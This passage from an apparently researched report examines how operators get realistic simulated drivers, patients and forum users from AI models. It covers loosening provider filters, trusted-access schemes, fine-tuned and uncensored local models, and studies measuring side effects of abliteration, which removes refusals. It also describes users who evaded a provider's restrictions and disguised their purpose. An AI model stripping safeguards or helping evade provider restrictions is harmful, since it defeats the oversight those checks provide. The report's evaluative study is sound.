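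*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a post on a Microsoft help forum, describes how the eligibility rule affected a start-up in spring 2026. The company had already set its filter to block only high-risk content. The filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell could see nothing high-risk, even after Bell removed every passage that someone might misread. The company applied for modified filters, but Microsoft rejected the application as "Unmanaged" and added that it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer.

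This is one customer's complaint, and outsiders can't inspect the blocked prompt, so it doesn't show how often Microsoft refuses such requests. The reason for the refusal is more informative, because Microsoft didn't object to the start-up's purpose or security, and a better application would not have helped. The start-up had been working for a year on a product that has to process sensitive material. A small clinic or town police academy without an account team should find out whether it is eligible for modified filters before it designs a course around them.

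*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, a monitor that Rush University Medical Center, a large hospital in Chicago, built on OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat through Azure. ASTRA reads conversations between a user and an AI therapist and flags eight kinds of risky behaviour, such as a user's thoughts of self-harm or a therapist's poor response to them. The team replaced the default filter with a custom policy that permits violent and risk-related language. This could mean either that the team loosened the filter's thresholds, which any customer can do, or that Microsoft agreed to switch the filter off.

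ASTRA shows that an operator can get text about suicide past a hosted filter, but because it only classifies conversations, it doesn't show whether the same model would convincingly play a suicidal patient. Clinicians wrote 100 conversations to test it. ASTRA matched the human raters every time on whether the user showed signs of self-harm, but missed about a quarter of the cases in which the AI therapist responded badly to those signs. It made at least one mistake in 22 of the conversations. Szoke and colleagues say it isn't ready for real-world use.

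A monitor like this could run beside a simulation and partly make up for a filter the operator has loosened, but the operator would have to tell it who is acting. In Montpellier, a monitor that only looked for suicidal language would have flagged Sophie in every session, even though it was the nurse who might need help.

### Schemes for verified professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic go further in two fields, cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge helps both defenders and attackers. They check who applicants are and what they do, then relax some safeguards for those they approve. An earlier Anthropic safety report describes the basic method, in which staff manually vet an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security before letting it use models without certain output filters.

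The most detailed current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25, and requires background checks for both. A company's own red team must also name its leader and supply evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

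OpenAI's equivalent opened in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported plans to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approval does not remove every safeguard or refusal, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a biology scheme for organisations only. They must appoint someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A third scheme gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the scheme's two tiers and a separate plan for US university laboratories.

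| Scheme | Who can apply | What approval changes | What the provider still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Cyber safeguards only | Anthropic retains data unless the customer has an exemption |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Organisations and individuals | Some safeguards on authorised defensive work | Approval does not bring zero data retention |
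| OpenAI, biology research | Vetted organisations | Access to general models for approved biology work | Incident reports within 24 hours, and further documents on request |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations; US university laboratories under their own plan | Access to specialist models, by tier | OpenAI monitors the lower tier more strictly than the upper one |

Anthropic's biology scheme is newer. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that its Fable models block professional biology questions, and that the company is working with the US government on access for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the scheme as invite-only in September.

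These schemes would help with a few sensitive simulations. A company that wants a model to play a hacker attacking its own network might qualify for Red Team Access, which covers "adversary emulation". OpenAI's biology terms allow supervised scientific education. But approval in one field doesn't extend to others. Anthropic states that its cyber scheme leaves all other safeguards in place, so an approved security team would get no more help simulating a violent driver or a suicidal patient than anyone else.

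Under the policy, Anthropic may offer adjusted safeguards in "select domains", with its cyber and life-sciences programmes given as examples. A police academy, clinic or social science laboratory would have to ask whether the company will consider something similar for simulation. These institutions have a reasonable case for lighter vetting, because a convincing simulation of a hostile driver, unlike a working exploit, gives nobody a new ability to do harm. The case is weaker for a simulated extremist recruiter, whose persuasive messages could also work outside the classroom.

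If providers applied the rules of their existing cyber schemes to simulations, companies that sell simulators would probably be left out. Anthropic does not yet accept cyber applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves, and OpenAI's cyber scheme excludes outside users. A trainee in a simulation prompts the model with every sentence. An academy that trained its own recruits could call that internal use, but a company that sold the same simulator to fifty academies could not. Small academies would be affected most, because they can't build a simulator and are the most likely to buy one.

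### Contracts and versions for governments

Some government bodies can negotiate different rules. Anthropic's policy allows it to sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a public agency's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its earlier announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, described such exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". The model may still refuse requests that such a contract permits, so an agency should negotiate over filters and refusals as well as permitted uses.

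Most police training probably needs no exception. The ordinary policy bars customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or charge, and from tracking people without their consent. It also bars predictive policing and battlefield management. Role-play with a fictional driver is not among the prohibited uses, and Anthropic says it does not exclude any industry as such. A force that modelled a real suspect to plan an arrest would be much closer to a prohibited use.

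A government version can also allow fewer uses than the commercial one. The terms of OpenAI's cyber scheme limit the government version to lawful defensive work for an approved public mission and rule out offensive operations. Contractors may use it only for that mission. This version would not help a military unit that wants a model to play an enemy commander.

Public agencies and providers have already clashed over who should set the limits. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, which draws on a report by Semafor, law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's policy, and its apparent refusal to allow surveillance angered the Trump administration. An agency can argue that legislatures and courts already decide what it may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Anthropic says it will adapt its rules for an agency only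 where it thinks the contract and safeguards adequately address the potential harm. The dispute is much more about surveillance than training, but it may affect a police academy that asks for modified access.

Some of that caution has appeared in the rules for the cyber scheme. In October 2026, Anthropic told applicants that it was more careful with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. By December, the passage was no longer on the page. A firm that builds police simulators should still expect questions about where its product will end up.

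### Traceable access and its price

The best argument for staying with the provider is that someone other than the operator can notice misuse and stop it. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, from Tom's Guide, reports that in 2026 Anthropic cut off several users who had evaded its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether they meant to make a weapon.

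The same case might worry an honest operator. Anthropic acted on a pattern that looked suspicious, and a course full of threats, abuse and suicidal talk could look suspicious too. Prior approval reduces that danger because the provider knows what to expect and whom to call, but it doesn't remove it. OpenAI's cyber and biology terms let the company suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund, so an academy could lose its simulator in the middle of a course. Any operator that depends on modified access needs a fallback, even if that is only an instructor with a script.

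Delay is rarely a serious objection to asking the provider. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days and for its middle tier within two weeks, although middle-tier decisions currently take longer because of demand. Collecting transcripts, fine-tuning a local model and testing it would take most organisations more than two weeks. Waiting is a serious problem only when the provider sets no deadline for its decision, as with Anthropic's top tier, or when the applicant is ineligible.

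The objection about exclusion is harder to answer. Bell's start-up did not qualify because of its status as a customer, and OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only US universities. Even an eligible applicant may struggle with the conditions. OpenAI requires customers in its cyber scheme to cover third-party claims that arise when someone uses their access in breach of the terms, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. Governments that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. A large hospital has lawyers and a security department to deal with such terms, but a crisis charity with six staff may not. Such charities would also find it hardest to secure a local model properly.

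Stapleton and colleagues, one of whom wrote from personal experience of suicidal thoughts, had a deeper objection to this gatekeeping. They argued that filters treated people with such experience as subjects to protect and shut them out as designers. They suggested that companies license models with filters suited to particular uses, such as a version of ChatGPT that could talk about suicide. Trusted access schemes have since brought something like this to security teams and biologists. These schemes are less suited to individuals and small charities, because they all favour applicants whose identity, institution and professional record a company can easily check.

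Confidentiality is the objection most likely to justify leaving a hosted provider. Anthropic's cyber scheme requires data retention by default, along with human review of automated safety flags, so company staff may read what a trainee wrote. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. A military unit with classified scenarios should not send them to an ordinary commercial service under any of these schemes.

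Many operators can avoid sending confidential details to the provider by changing their material. Sophie Moreau is fictional, and the staff in Montpellier talked to her anonymously, so the provider received neither a real patient's history nor a named nurse's mistakes. A police academy can likewise invent its drivers and give recruits numbered accounts. If a scenario needs real case details to be useful, the argument for a local model is much stronger, whatever the refusal rate.

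For everyone else, it makes sense to ask the provider first, and a narrow request is more likely to succeed than a general one. The operator can attach the failed conversations, with their stop codes, and ask for looser treatment of violent language only. It can also name the people who will use the account and offer to leave abuse monitoring on. It should set a date by which the course needs a working system, and test a local candidate on the same scenes while it waits.

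## Judging whether the replacement simulates people better

A local model that seldom refuses may still simulate a driver, a patient or an online crowd poorly. Small models fine-tuned on real conversations have shown encouraging results in published comparisons, but most of these measure only how convincing single replies are. None measured whether trainees did better at work afterwards, and none compared the same model with and without its refusals in the same simulation.

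### Three things "realistic" can mean

People who call a simulation realistic may be making any of these claims:

- **Convincing replies.** Someone who knows the setting finds the simulated person's words believable.
- **Realistic patterns.** Over many conversations, simulated people behave as real ones do. About the right share of drivers lose their temper, for instance, and at about the right moment.
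- **Effective training.** People who practise with the simulation do better afterwards with real drivers or patients.

A simulation can do well by one standard and badly by another. If every simulated driver swears convincingly, each reply may seem realistic, but recruits will learn to expect a fight at every stop. A colleague reading from a script may be unconvincing but still teach recruits to step back and lower their voices. A police academy ultimately needs effective training, while a social scientist needs realistic patterns across posts, because the conclusions will be about a group.

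### Civilians in police encounters

For the police trainer behind the traffic-stop example, Hasan and colleagues collected about 5,000 videos from 23 channels on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. A language model checked each transcript for 30 features, such as whether police were present and whether the encounter escalated, and the team kept 1,500 encounters. Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed these and labelled the speakers for about $120, and the team replaced names and places with placeholders. The resulting transcripts contain 285,887 turns of dialogue. Two people checked 100 of the videos and found errors in fewer than 1% of the words, but a speaker-labelling error rate of 6% to 8%. The labelling errors are more worrying, because a model trained on mislabelled lines learns to make the driver talk like the officer.

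The team fine-tuned five models of under 4 billion parameters on 1,350 encounters and tested them on the other 150. At each turn, the model received what the real officer had said and wrote the civilian's reply. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored the replies out of 100 for natural language, plausible behaviour and fit with the character. The table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores. GPT-5.4 scored the models up to 1.5 points lower but ranked the fine-tuned models and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same order.

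| Model | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 35.4 | 62.1 |
| Granite 3.0 (2B) | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36.1 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| Falcon 3 (3B) | 30.2 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (hosted) | 55.4 | – |

Two experts, a police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention specialist, rated replies from 12 scenarios without knowing which model had written them. They gave the fine-tuned Qwen 4.28 out of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.90 and the fine-tuned Llama 3.66. The two untuned small models they rated both scored below 2.31. The AI judges had ranked the fine-tuned Llama above Gemini, but the experts ranked it below. So although the two sets of scores correlate strongly (0.81), an operator shouldn't use an AI judge to choose between models with similar scores.

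These results are strong evidence for fine-tuning a small model before using it as a driver, but weaker evidence for replacing a hosted model with it. Only three of the five fine-tuned models beat Gemini on realism, and the experts' preference for Qwen is based on two people and 12 scenarios. Gemini had instructions and sample exchanges, but no training on the 1,350 encounters. Google also had a better model by then, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the team used as a judge but did not test as a civilian.

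The local model's clearest advantage was speed, one of the project's main aims. The fine-tuned Qwen replied in 0.38 seconds, about nine times as fast as Gemini. Refusals were not among the stated reasons for the project, but Hasan and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models too polite for the role, and they blame it for Falcon's small improvement. However, Granite, which they list as a safety-aligned model, improved the most, by 28.1 points. They did not measure refusals in any model, so their explanation is a guess.

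People tend to post police videos when something dramatic happens, and the team's filter then removed encounters without enough tension. A model trained on the remaining encounters could be convincing in a confrontation but much too confrontational for an ordinary stop. The main test would not reveal this, because the officer's lines came from the recording and could not respond to what the model had just said.

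In a further test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the officer and conversations ran freely. The fine-tuned Qwen scored best on both realism and how often the encounter calmed down. The second result is hard to interpret, since a suspect who gives in too easily would also score well on it. Hasan and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as validation for field training. They call it "an open empirical question" whether practice with these models improves officers' decisions or reduces their use of force.

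### Patients with depression

Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eeyore* that developers train general-purpose commercial models to be positive, supportive and safe, and that this training limits how well any prompt can make them imitate depressive speech, such as talk of self-harm.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 3,042 conversations that showed signs of depression, including Reddit threads, transcripts of counselling videos and conversations in which crowdworkers sought emotional support. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a profile of each person's circumstances, symptoms and distorted patterns of thought, and six experts judged 85.2% of the traits they checked to be accurate. They then trained the Llama model to produce the person's actual words from the profile and the conversation so far.

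The next stage used pairs of replies, one better than the other. To obtain worse replies cheaply, Liu and colleagues changed 30% of a profile, for example by turning a severe symptom into a mild one, and had the model answer from the altered version. For each pair, the training reduces

−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in the log-probability of the better and the worse reply since this stage began, β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result gets smaller as the better reply gains on the worse one. The model's own replies supplied 1,933 of these pairs. Mental health professionals supplied the last 250 by choosing between two replies during live conversations.

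Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then talked to the finished model, Eeyore, and to GPT-4o under two published prompting methods, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. Eeyore had the highest average on all five rating scales, which included natural wording and subtle emotion. With so few raters, some of the differences were not statistically significant. An AI interviewer scored the three almost equally. Eeyore got 4.29 out of 5 for matching the severity of symptoms, and the two GPT-4o versions got 4.28 and 4.22.

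Eeyore's success suggests that prompting has limits, but it doesn't show that an operator must remove a model's safety training to get past them. Liu and colleagues started from the chat version of Llama, which Meta had already trained to be helpful and safe, and they report no separate step to remove refusals. They also didn't fine-tune GPT-4o on the same conversations or ask the experts to rate the original Llama, so Eeyore's advantage could have come from the data, the base model or both.

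Some evidence suggests that the base model helped. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) had seven models play depressed patients under the same two prompting methods, with no fine-tuning. They measured how closely the overall patterns matched human conversations from the Eeyore collection. Llama 3.1 8B, Eeyore's base model, came first with 61.8 out of 100 under Patient-Ψ. GPT-4.1 mini, the only hosted model tested, scored 51.3 under the same method.

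Even the better simulated patients behaved unlike the human ones. Human messages averaged 18 words, while simulated patients' averages ranged from 64 to 319. At every point in the first 16 turns, over 40% of the human patients were still stuck in their problem. Simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn and were becoming noticeably more positive by the fourth. At any turn, 30% to 50% of human messages were emotionally neutral, but simulated patients hardly ever wrote a neutral message after the first turn.

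The scoring makes the size of these gaps visible. For length, Hoang and colleagues used

100 × exp(−|ln(s/h)|)

where s is the simulated average and h the human one. A patient who talks twice as much as a real one scores 50, and no model in the test reached 44.

A rater who sees only one reply would miss most of this, but a trainee therapist practising with simulated patients who brighten after four exchanges may learn to expect that from ordinary reassurance. Six of the seven models were open-weight, so moving to an open-weight model would not by itself solve the problem. Changing the prompting method can do more. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 46.6 under Patient-Ψ and 33.3 under Roleplay-doh, a bigger gap than the one between Llama and GPT-4.1 mini.

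Twenty mental health professionals compared conversations from simulators at least four places apart in the ranking, and their majority choice agreed with the ranking about 92% of the time. The fine-tuned Eeyore was not ranked, so we don't know whether training on real conversations prevents the early recovery. The human conversations are also an imperfect standard because some were acted or crowdsourced. Of the 1,543 people in the Eeyore collection whose age GPT-4o could identify, only 53 were 45 or older, so a clinic for older people would need to check that its simulated patients don't all sound young.

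### People reporting incidents on campus

In *VicSim*, Li, Liu and Huang (2025) simulated people who report incidents to campus safety teams by text message. Their chats came from a system that more than 200 colleges and universities use. The incidents include thefts, suspicious behaviour and noisy neighbours, so "victim" covers a wide range of distress.

Li and colleagues built their simulator by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on chats from 2018 and 2019. They also trained a second model to distinguish the simulator's messages from real ones, and rewarded the simulator when its messages passed as real. The second model relied heavily on punctuation, because real people often leave off the final full stop, and the simulator learned to leave it off too. This made its messages look more human without changing how the simulated people behaved. Even then, more than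 55% of its messages contained no mistakes, compared with fewer than 6% of the real ones.

Crowdworkers read part of a conversation and rated three versions of the next message, written by the real person, VicSim and GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's messages significantly less human than the real ones. VicSim's ratings were not significantly different from the real person's, but this doesn't prove that VicSim is as good as a real person, because a survey can easily miss a modest difference. Some raters admitted that they didn't know how people write in an emergency. In one case, raters preferred VicSim's confident report of a crack pipe to the real witness's "Maybe a hookah I think?", although dispatchers have to learn to handle vague answers like the witness's.

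The paper criticizes GPT-4 for inventing details and for expressing emotions in a different pattern from people, who express most of their distress early on, but not for refusals. The charge of invention is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 left out more of the scenario than VicSim but, by one measure, did not make up more. GPT-4 mentioned 13.1% of the key facts in the scenario, compared with 22.7% for VicSim and 31.3% for real people. Of the key details GPT-4 gave, 40.2% came from the scenario, compared with 36.7% of VicSim's.

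The emotions in VicSim's messages changed over a chat more like real people's than GPT-4's did, but they were too strong. Its messages averaged 17 words, compared with 10 for real people, and its longer messages contained more emotional words. In one chat, a dispatcher promised to tell officers about a neighbour's singing. The real person replied "Excellent, thank you", while VicSim's simulated person complained that nobody had come for 20 minutes. Li and colleagues did not test the system with trainee dispatchers, so its effect on their work is unknown.

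### A forum of simulated users

Social scientists who simulate a whole community have a stronger reason to avoid a polite model, because politeness can distort what they are studying. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) recreated the technology section of Voat, a defunct forum similar to Reddit. They expected standard models to drift towards courtesy and agreement, so they chose an uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, and ran it locally, partly to let other researchers repeat the work.

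Each simulated user had an age, an education, a right-of-centre political leaning, some interests and a tendency towards toxic language, set at the lowest level for 80% of users and the highest for 5%. When a user became active, the software offered a short, random menu of actions such as posting, commenting or reading, and the model chose one. The team ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum. Repeating the simulation matters because a single run could match or miss the forum by luck.

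| Measure | Simulation | Real Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Mean toxicity, all texts (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Mean toxicity, posts that open a thread | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Threads started by the most active 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Pairs of users who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |

The simulated forum was about the right size, but much of that match was built in because the team had set its growth and activity using other periods from Voat. Almost every simulated topic (99.6%) had a counterpart on Voat, but this was also to be expected because the simulated users shared links from Voat and had matching interests.

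The simulation did worse at reproducing the structure of the community, which nobody had built in. On the real forum, a few very active people started nearly a third of the threads. In the simulation, activity was spread much more evenly, and the same people interacted repeatedly less often. That would be a serious fault in a study of how a handful of users can dominate a forum.

Toxicity here is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. The overall averages of 0.143 and 0.119 are fairly close because two opposite errors partly cancel out. Simulated posts that opened a thread were about 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 0.85 times as toxic. Real users mostly opened mildly and became hostile in the replies, whereas simulated users were often hostile from the start.

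Tomašević and colleagues suspect that the characters' descriptions, the instructions for opening posts and the choice of links affected how toxic the posts were. In a shorter test, neutral character descriptions reduced average toxicity by 46.7%. The simulated users also had no memory of earlier exchanges, which may be why their quarrels didn't escalate. An uncensored model let the team produce hostile posts, but most of the remaining work was getting the right amount of hostility in the right places.

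### An uncensored model that stayed polite

Another simulated social network shows how much the prompt can affect a simulation. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) set out to test ways of moderating abusive users. They tried different instructions with an uncensored version of SOLAR, an open-weight model of about 10 billion parameters.

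By the team's threshold, 0.03% of the model's texts were toxic when the instructions did not mention toxic language, 27.43% when they allowed it, and 8.12% when they told the model to decide according to the character's personality and the situation.

To choose between these prompts, Fidone and colleagues compared the spread of toxicity scores with that of real Reddit comments. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

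Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the shares of texts that fall into each band of scores in the two collections. It is 0 when the two spreads are identical. The prompt that ignored toxicity gave 1.37, the permissive one 0.57 and the one that relied on personality 0.07.

The same uncensored model was far too polite or far too abusive depending on a few lines of instructions. An operator who compares a hosted model given a hasty prompt with an uncensored model given a careful one could easily attribute an improvement to the lack of refusals when it came from the prompt.

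The close match of 0.07 is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the team picked that prompt for its match to the Reddit data. A pattern they did not tune is a better check. Disagreeable people wrote more toxic comments both on Reddit and in the simulation, but the simulation exaggerated this tendency. The correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.18 for real users and −0.32 for simulated ones.

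The simulation was meant to predict how users respond to moderation. Personal warnings, written by a model for each offender, reduced total toxicity by between 8% and 11% in four of five runs and made no difference in the other. Fidone and colleagues conclude that personal warnings work better than a standard one. But they did not compare the simulated users' reactions with those of real people who had received such warnings, and no human judges assessed how realistic the posts were. A platform could use the result to decide what to test on real users, but changing its policy on this evidence alone would be a mistake.

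### Imitations that go too far

Models with ordinary safety training can also be more toxic than the people they imitate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to posts that those users had answered. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the hosted model, and the other five were open-weight.

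When the models were given only a user's political leaning, they seldom wrote anything toxic. When they were also given the user's biography and 30 of the user's posts, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, a small open-weight model also from Google, wrote toxic replies more often than the real users, whose rate was about 5%.

Some of the real users were abusive, so Nudo and colleagues also ranked each model reply by toxicity against the user's 30 sample posts. Faithful imitations should fall in the more toxic half about as often as in the less toxic half. For most models, the replies fell in the more toxic half more often, and the Google models' replies often ranked at the very top. The test is imperfect because a reply to a heated political post may well be angrier than a user's average post. Comparing the models' replies with the users' actual replies avoids that problem, and the Google models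 were more toxic in that comparison too.

The models exaggerated political positions and writing style as well as insults. With only a political label, DeepSeek's replies for Republican users took a Republican position about 45% of the time. With the sample posts, this rose to 95%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Over 49% of Mistral's replies contained emojis and hashtags, while about 13% of the real replies had an emoji and about 4% a hashtag. The models seem to overemphasize whatever is most noticeable about a person, much as the fictional villains were openly aggressive when they should have been scheming.

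An operator whose simulated users are too mild can try adding real examples to the prompt before looking for an uncensored model. The examples may make the users too toxic, and an uncensored model would probably not correct that. Toxicity rates from different studies can't settle which approach is better, because Tomašević and colleagues averaged one classifier's scores, while Fidone and colleagues and Nudo and colleagues counted texts that scored above 0.6 on a different classifier, Google's Perspective API.

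### Which kind of realism the evidence supports

The strongest evidence is for convincing replies, and it comes from models that learned from real conversations. The evidence on patterns is mixed, and there is almost none on training.

| Simulation | Convincing replies | Realistic patterns | Effective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians in police encounters | Yes, for the best fine-tuned model, on a small expert test | No test of how often encounters should escalate | No test |
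| Patients with depression (Eeyore) | Yes, though some differences were not significant | No test; similar simulators without fine-tuning talked too much and improved too fast | No test |
| People reporting campus incidents | Partly; crowdworkers found no clear difference from real messages | Partly; the course of emotion was similar, but messages were too long and too emotional | No test |
| The Voat forum | No human ratings | Partly; size and topics matched, but not the structure or the placement of toxicity | Not its purpose |
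| The moderation experiment | No human ratings | Partly; the spread of toxicity matched after the team chose the prompt for it | Not its purpose; no check against real users' reactions |
| Users of X | No human ratings | No; most models exaggerated | Not its purpose |

The hospital trial in Montpellier came closer to measuring an effect on trainees, but it recorded how ready they felt to take on a suicidal patient rather than what they did afterward.

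An operator can use the table to judge a supplier's claims. If a company says its simulated driver is more realistic because officers liked it, their approval is evidence that its replies are convincing. It is only weak evidence that recruits will meet the right mix of drivers, and no evidence that they will handle real drivers better.

### The comparison nobody in these studies made

To find out how much refusals harm a simulation, researchers would have to run the same model with and without them, keeping everything else the same. Hasan and colleagues changed the training data, while Liu and colleagues changed the base model, the data and the method together. Tomašević and colleagues and Fidone and colleagues used only uncensored models, so they had no ordinary model for comparison. Tomašević and colleagues suggest such a comparison as a natural next step, keeping the forum fixed while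 testing uncensored models, ordinary ones and ones trained not to flatter.

Model families differ in much more than their refusals, so a cleaner test would compare four versions of one open-weight model: the original, a fine-tuned version, a version with its refusals removed, and one with both changes. It would also include a hosted model with a well-developed prompt.

| Comparison | What it would show |
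|---|---|
| Original and fine-tuned | What real conversations add |
| Original and refusals removed | What refusals cost when the operator relies on prompts |
| Fine-tuned, with and without refusals | Whether refusals still cost anything after training on real conversations |
| Hosted model and the best local version | Whether the switch is worthwhile |

The comparison between the fine-tuned versions with and without refusals matters most for safety. If they play the driver equally well, the operator can keep the refusals without making the simulation worse. There is some reason to expect this, because fine-tuning made the police models more convincing without any reported step to remove refusals. If the version without refusals is clearly better, the operator has to weigh the better simulation against the safety of keeping refusals. Researchers would also need to check what else removing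 them had changed, including the model's judgement.

Each version of the model would need testing with several prompts. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same character in plain prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. Changing only the format moved the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, but by only 1 point in another model. A single prompt could therefore make removing refusals look very useful or pointless, depending on which version of the model it suited.

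Ye and colleagues argue that how thoroughly researchers check a simulation should depend on the claim they use it to support. If they use it only to suggest a hypothesis, they need to show that the result isn't a quirk of one prompt or model. They need more evidence if they use it to explain why people behave as they do, and the most if they use it to guide policy. By that standard, a social scientist could use the Voat simulation to think of questions about online hostility, but should be wary of using it to explain the causes of that hostility.

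For effective training, the academy would have to test recruits instead of models. It could assign them at random to practise with the local model, the hosted model or the usual role-play with colleagues. Weeks later, actors could play drivers for all of them, and assessors who did not know how each recruit had trained could score what they did. A common rule of thumb puts the number of people each group needs at about

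16/d²

where d is the expected difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a fairly large difference of half a standard deviation, each group needs about 64 recruits, or 192 for all three. An academy that trains 40 recruits a year would take almost five years to reach that number, so several academies would have to run the trial together.

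## Checking what else changed in the model

In published tests, removing models' refusals also changed how they judged uncertain situations and how well they answered factual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training that the operator meant to keep. Counting only refusals would leave many of these changes undetected.

### 21,600 decisions with nothing to refuse

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) made the cleanest comparison, using share prices. It compared two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B, with versions that a single developer had abliterated. Abliteration, a common way of making uncensored models, edits the parameters to suppress refusals.

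Each of the four versions played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' reports and a debate about a company, predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, stated its confidence and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction. Each version made 5,400 decisions, for a total of 21,600.

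The original models never refused this task, so any difference in the modified versions was a side effect of removing refusals. Weekly share prices are nearly impossible to predict, and no version showed any skill at it, so a consistent difference between versions reflects an inclination rather than better judgement.

| Measure | Gemma 4, after refusal removal | Qwen 3, after refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
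| Predictions of a rise | Up 12.2 percentage points | Up 7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | Down 0.008 | Up 0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Length of the self-criticism | Up 4.0 words | Up 7.4 words |

A rising market cannot explain the extra optimism, because both versions of each model read the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Freer expression alone doesn't explain it either, because that should have made both altered models more confident. Gemma became slightly less confident, and the share of its predictions with a stated confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%. Yet it was no more likely than before to change its answer when asked again, so an operator shouldn't treat a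 model's stated confidence as a measure of how decisively it will act.

The optimism result is the firmest because it was the only one of three preregistered hypotheses that the data confirmed. The result on uncertainty words is more tentative because Fafuła drew up the word list after the run. The experiment used only one task, in Polish, and one developer's alterations. The extra optimism could also be part of a general shift towards agreeableness. Settling this would require a test outside finance.

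Some apparent side effects came from faulty files. The altered Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the right template. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed with different software, and its main finding did not hold in the cleaner comparison. An operator who finds a downloaded uncensored model erratic may be seeing the effects of a formatting error.

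### Five optimistic choices in a war game

A modest shift in single decisions can add up over a game. Suppose a model plays a commander who repeatedly chooses between attacking and holding back, where attacking is the optimistic choice. If the model has a 50% chance of attacking each time, the chance that it attacks five times in a row is about 3%. If removing refusals raised the probability of attacking by Gemma's 12.2 points, to 62.2%, the chance of five attacks in a row would be about 9%. With Qwen's 7.4 points, it would be about 6%.

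This calculation assumes that the shift carries over from shares to warfare, which Fafuła did not test. It also assumes that the original model attacks exactly half the time, the shift is the same at every step, and the five choices are independent. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because a commander's second decision depends on how the first one went. If the first choice determined the other four, the chance of five attacks would rise only from 50% to 62.2%.

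Even a tripling would be hard to notice in a single game, where each attack might look reasonable. It would matter much more to an analyst who ran hundreds of games and counted how many escalated. A social scientist using an uncensored model, such as the one behind the simulated Voat forum, has the same problem if the study depends on how hopeful or certain the simulated people are.

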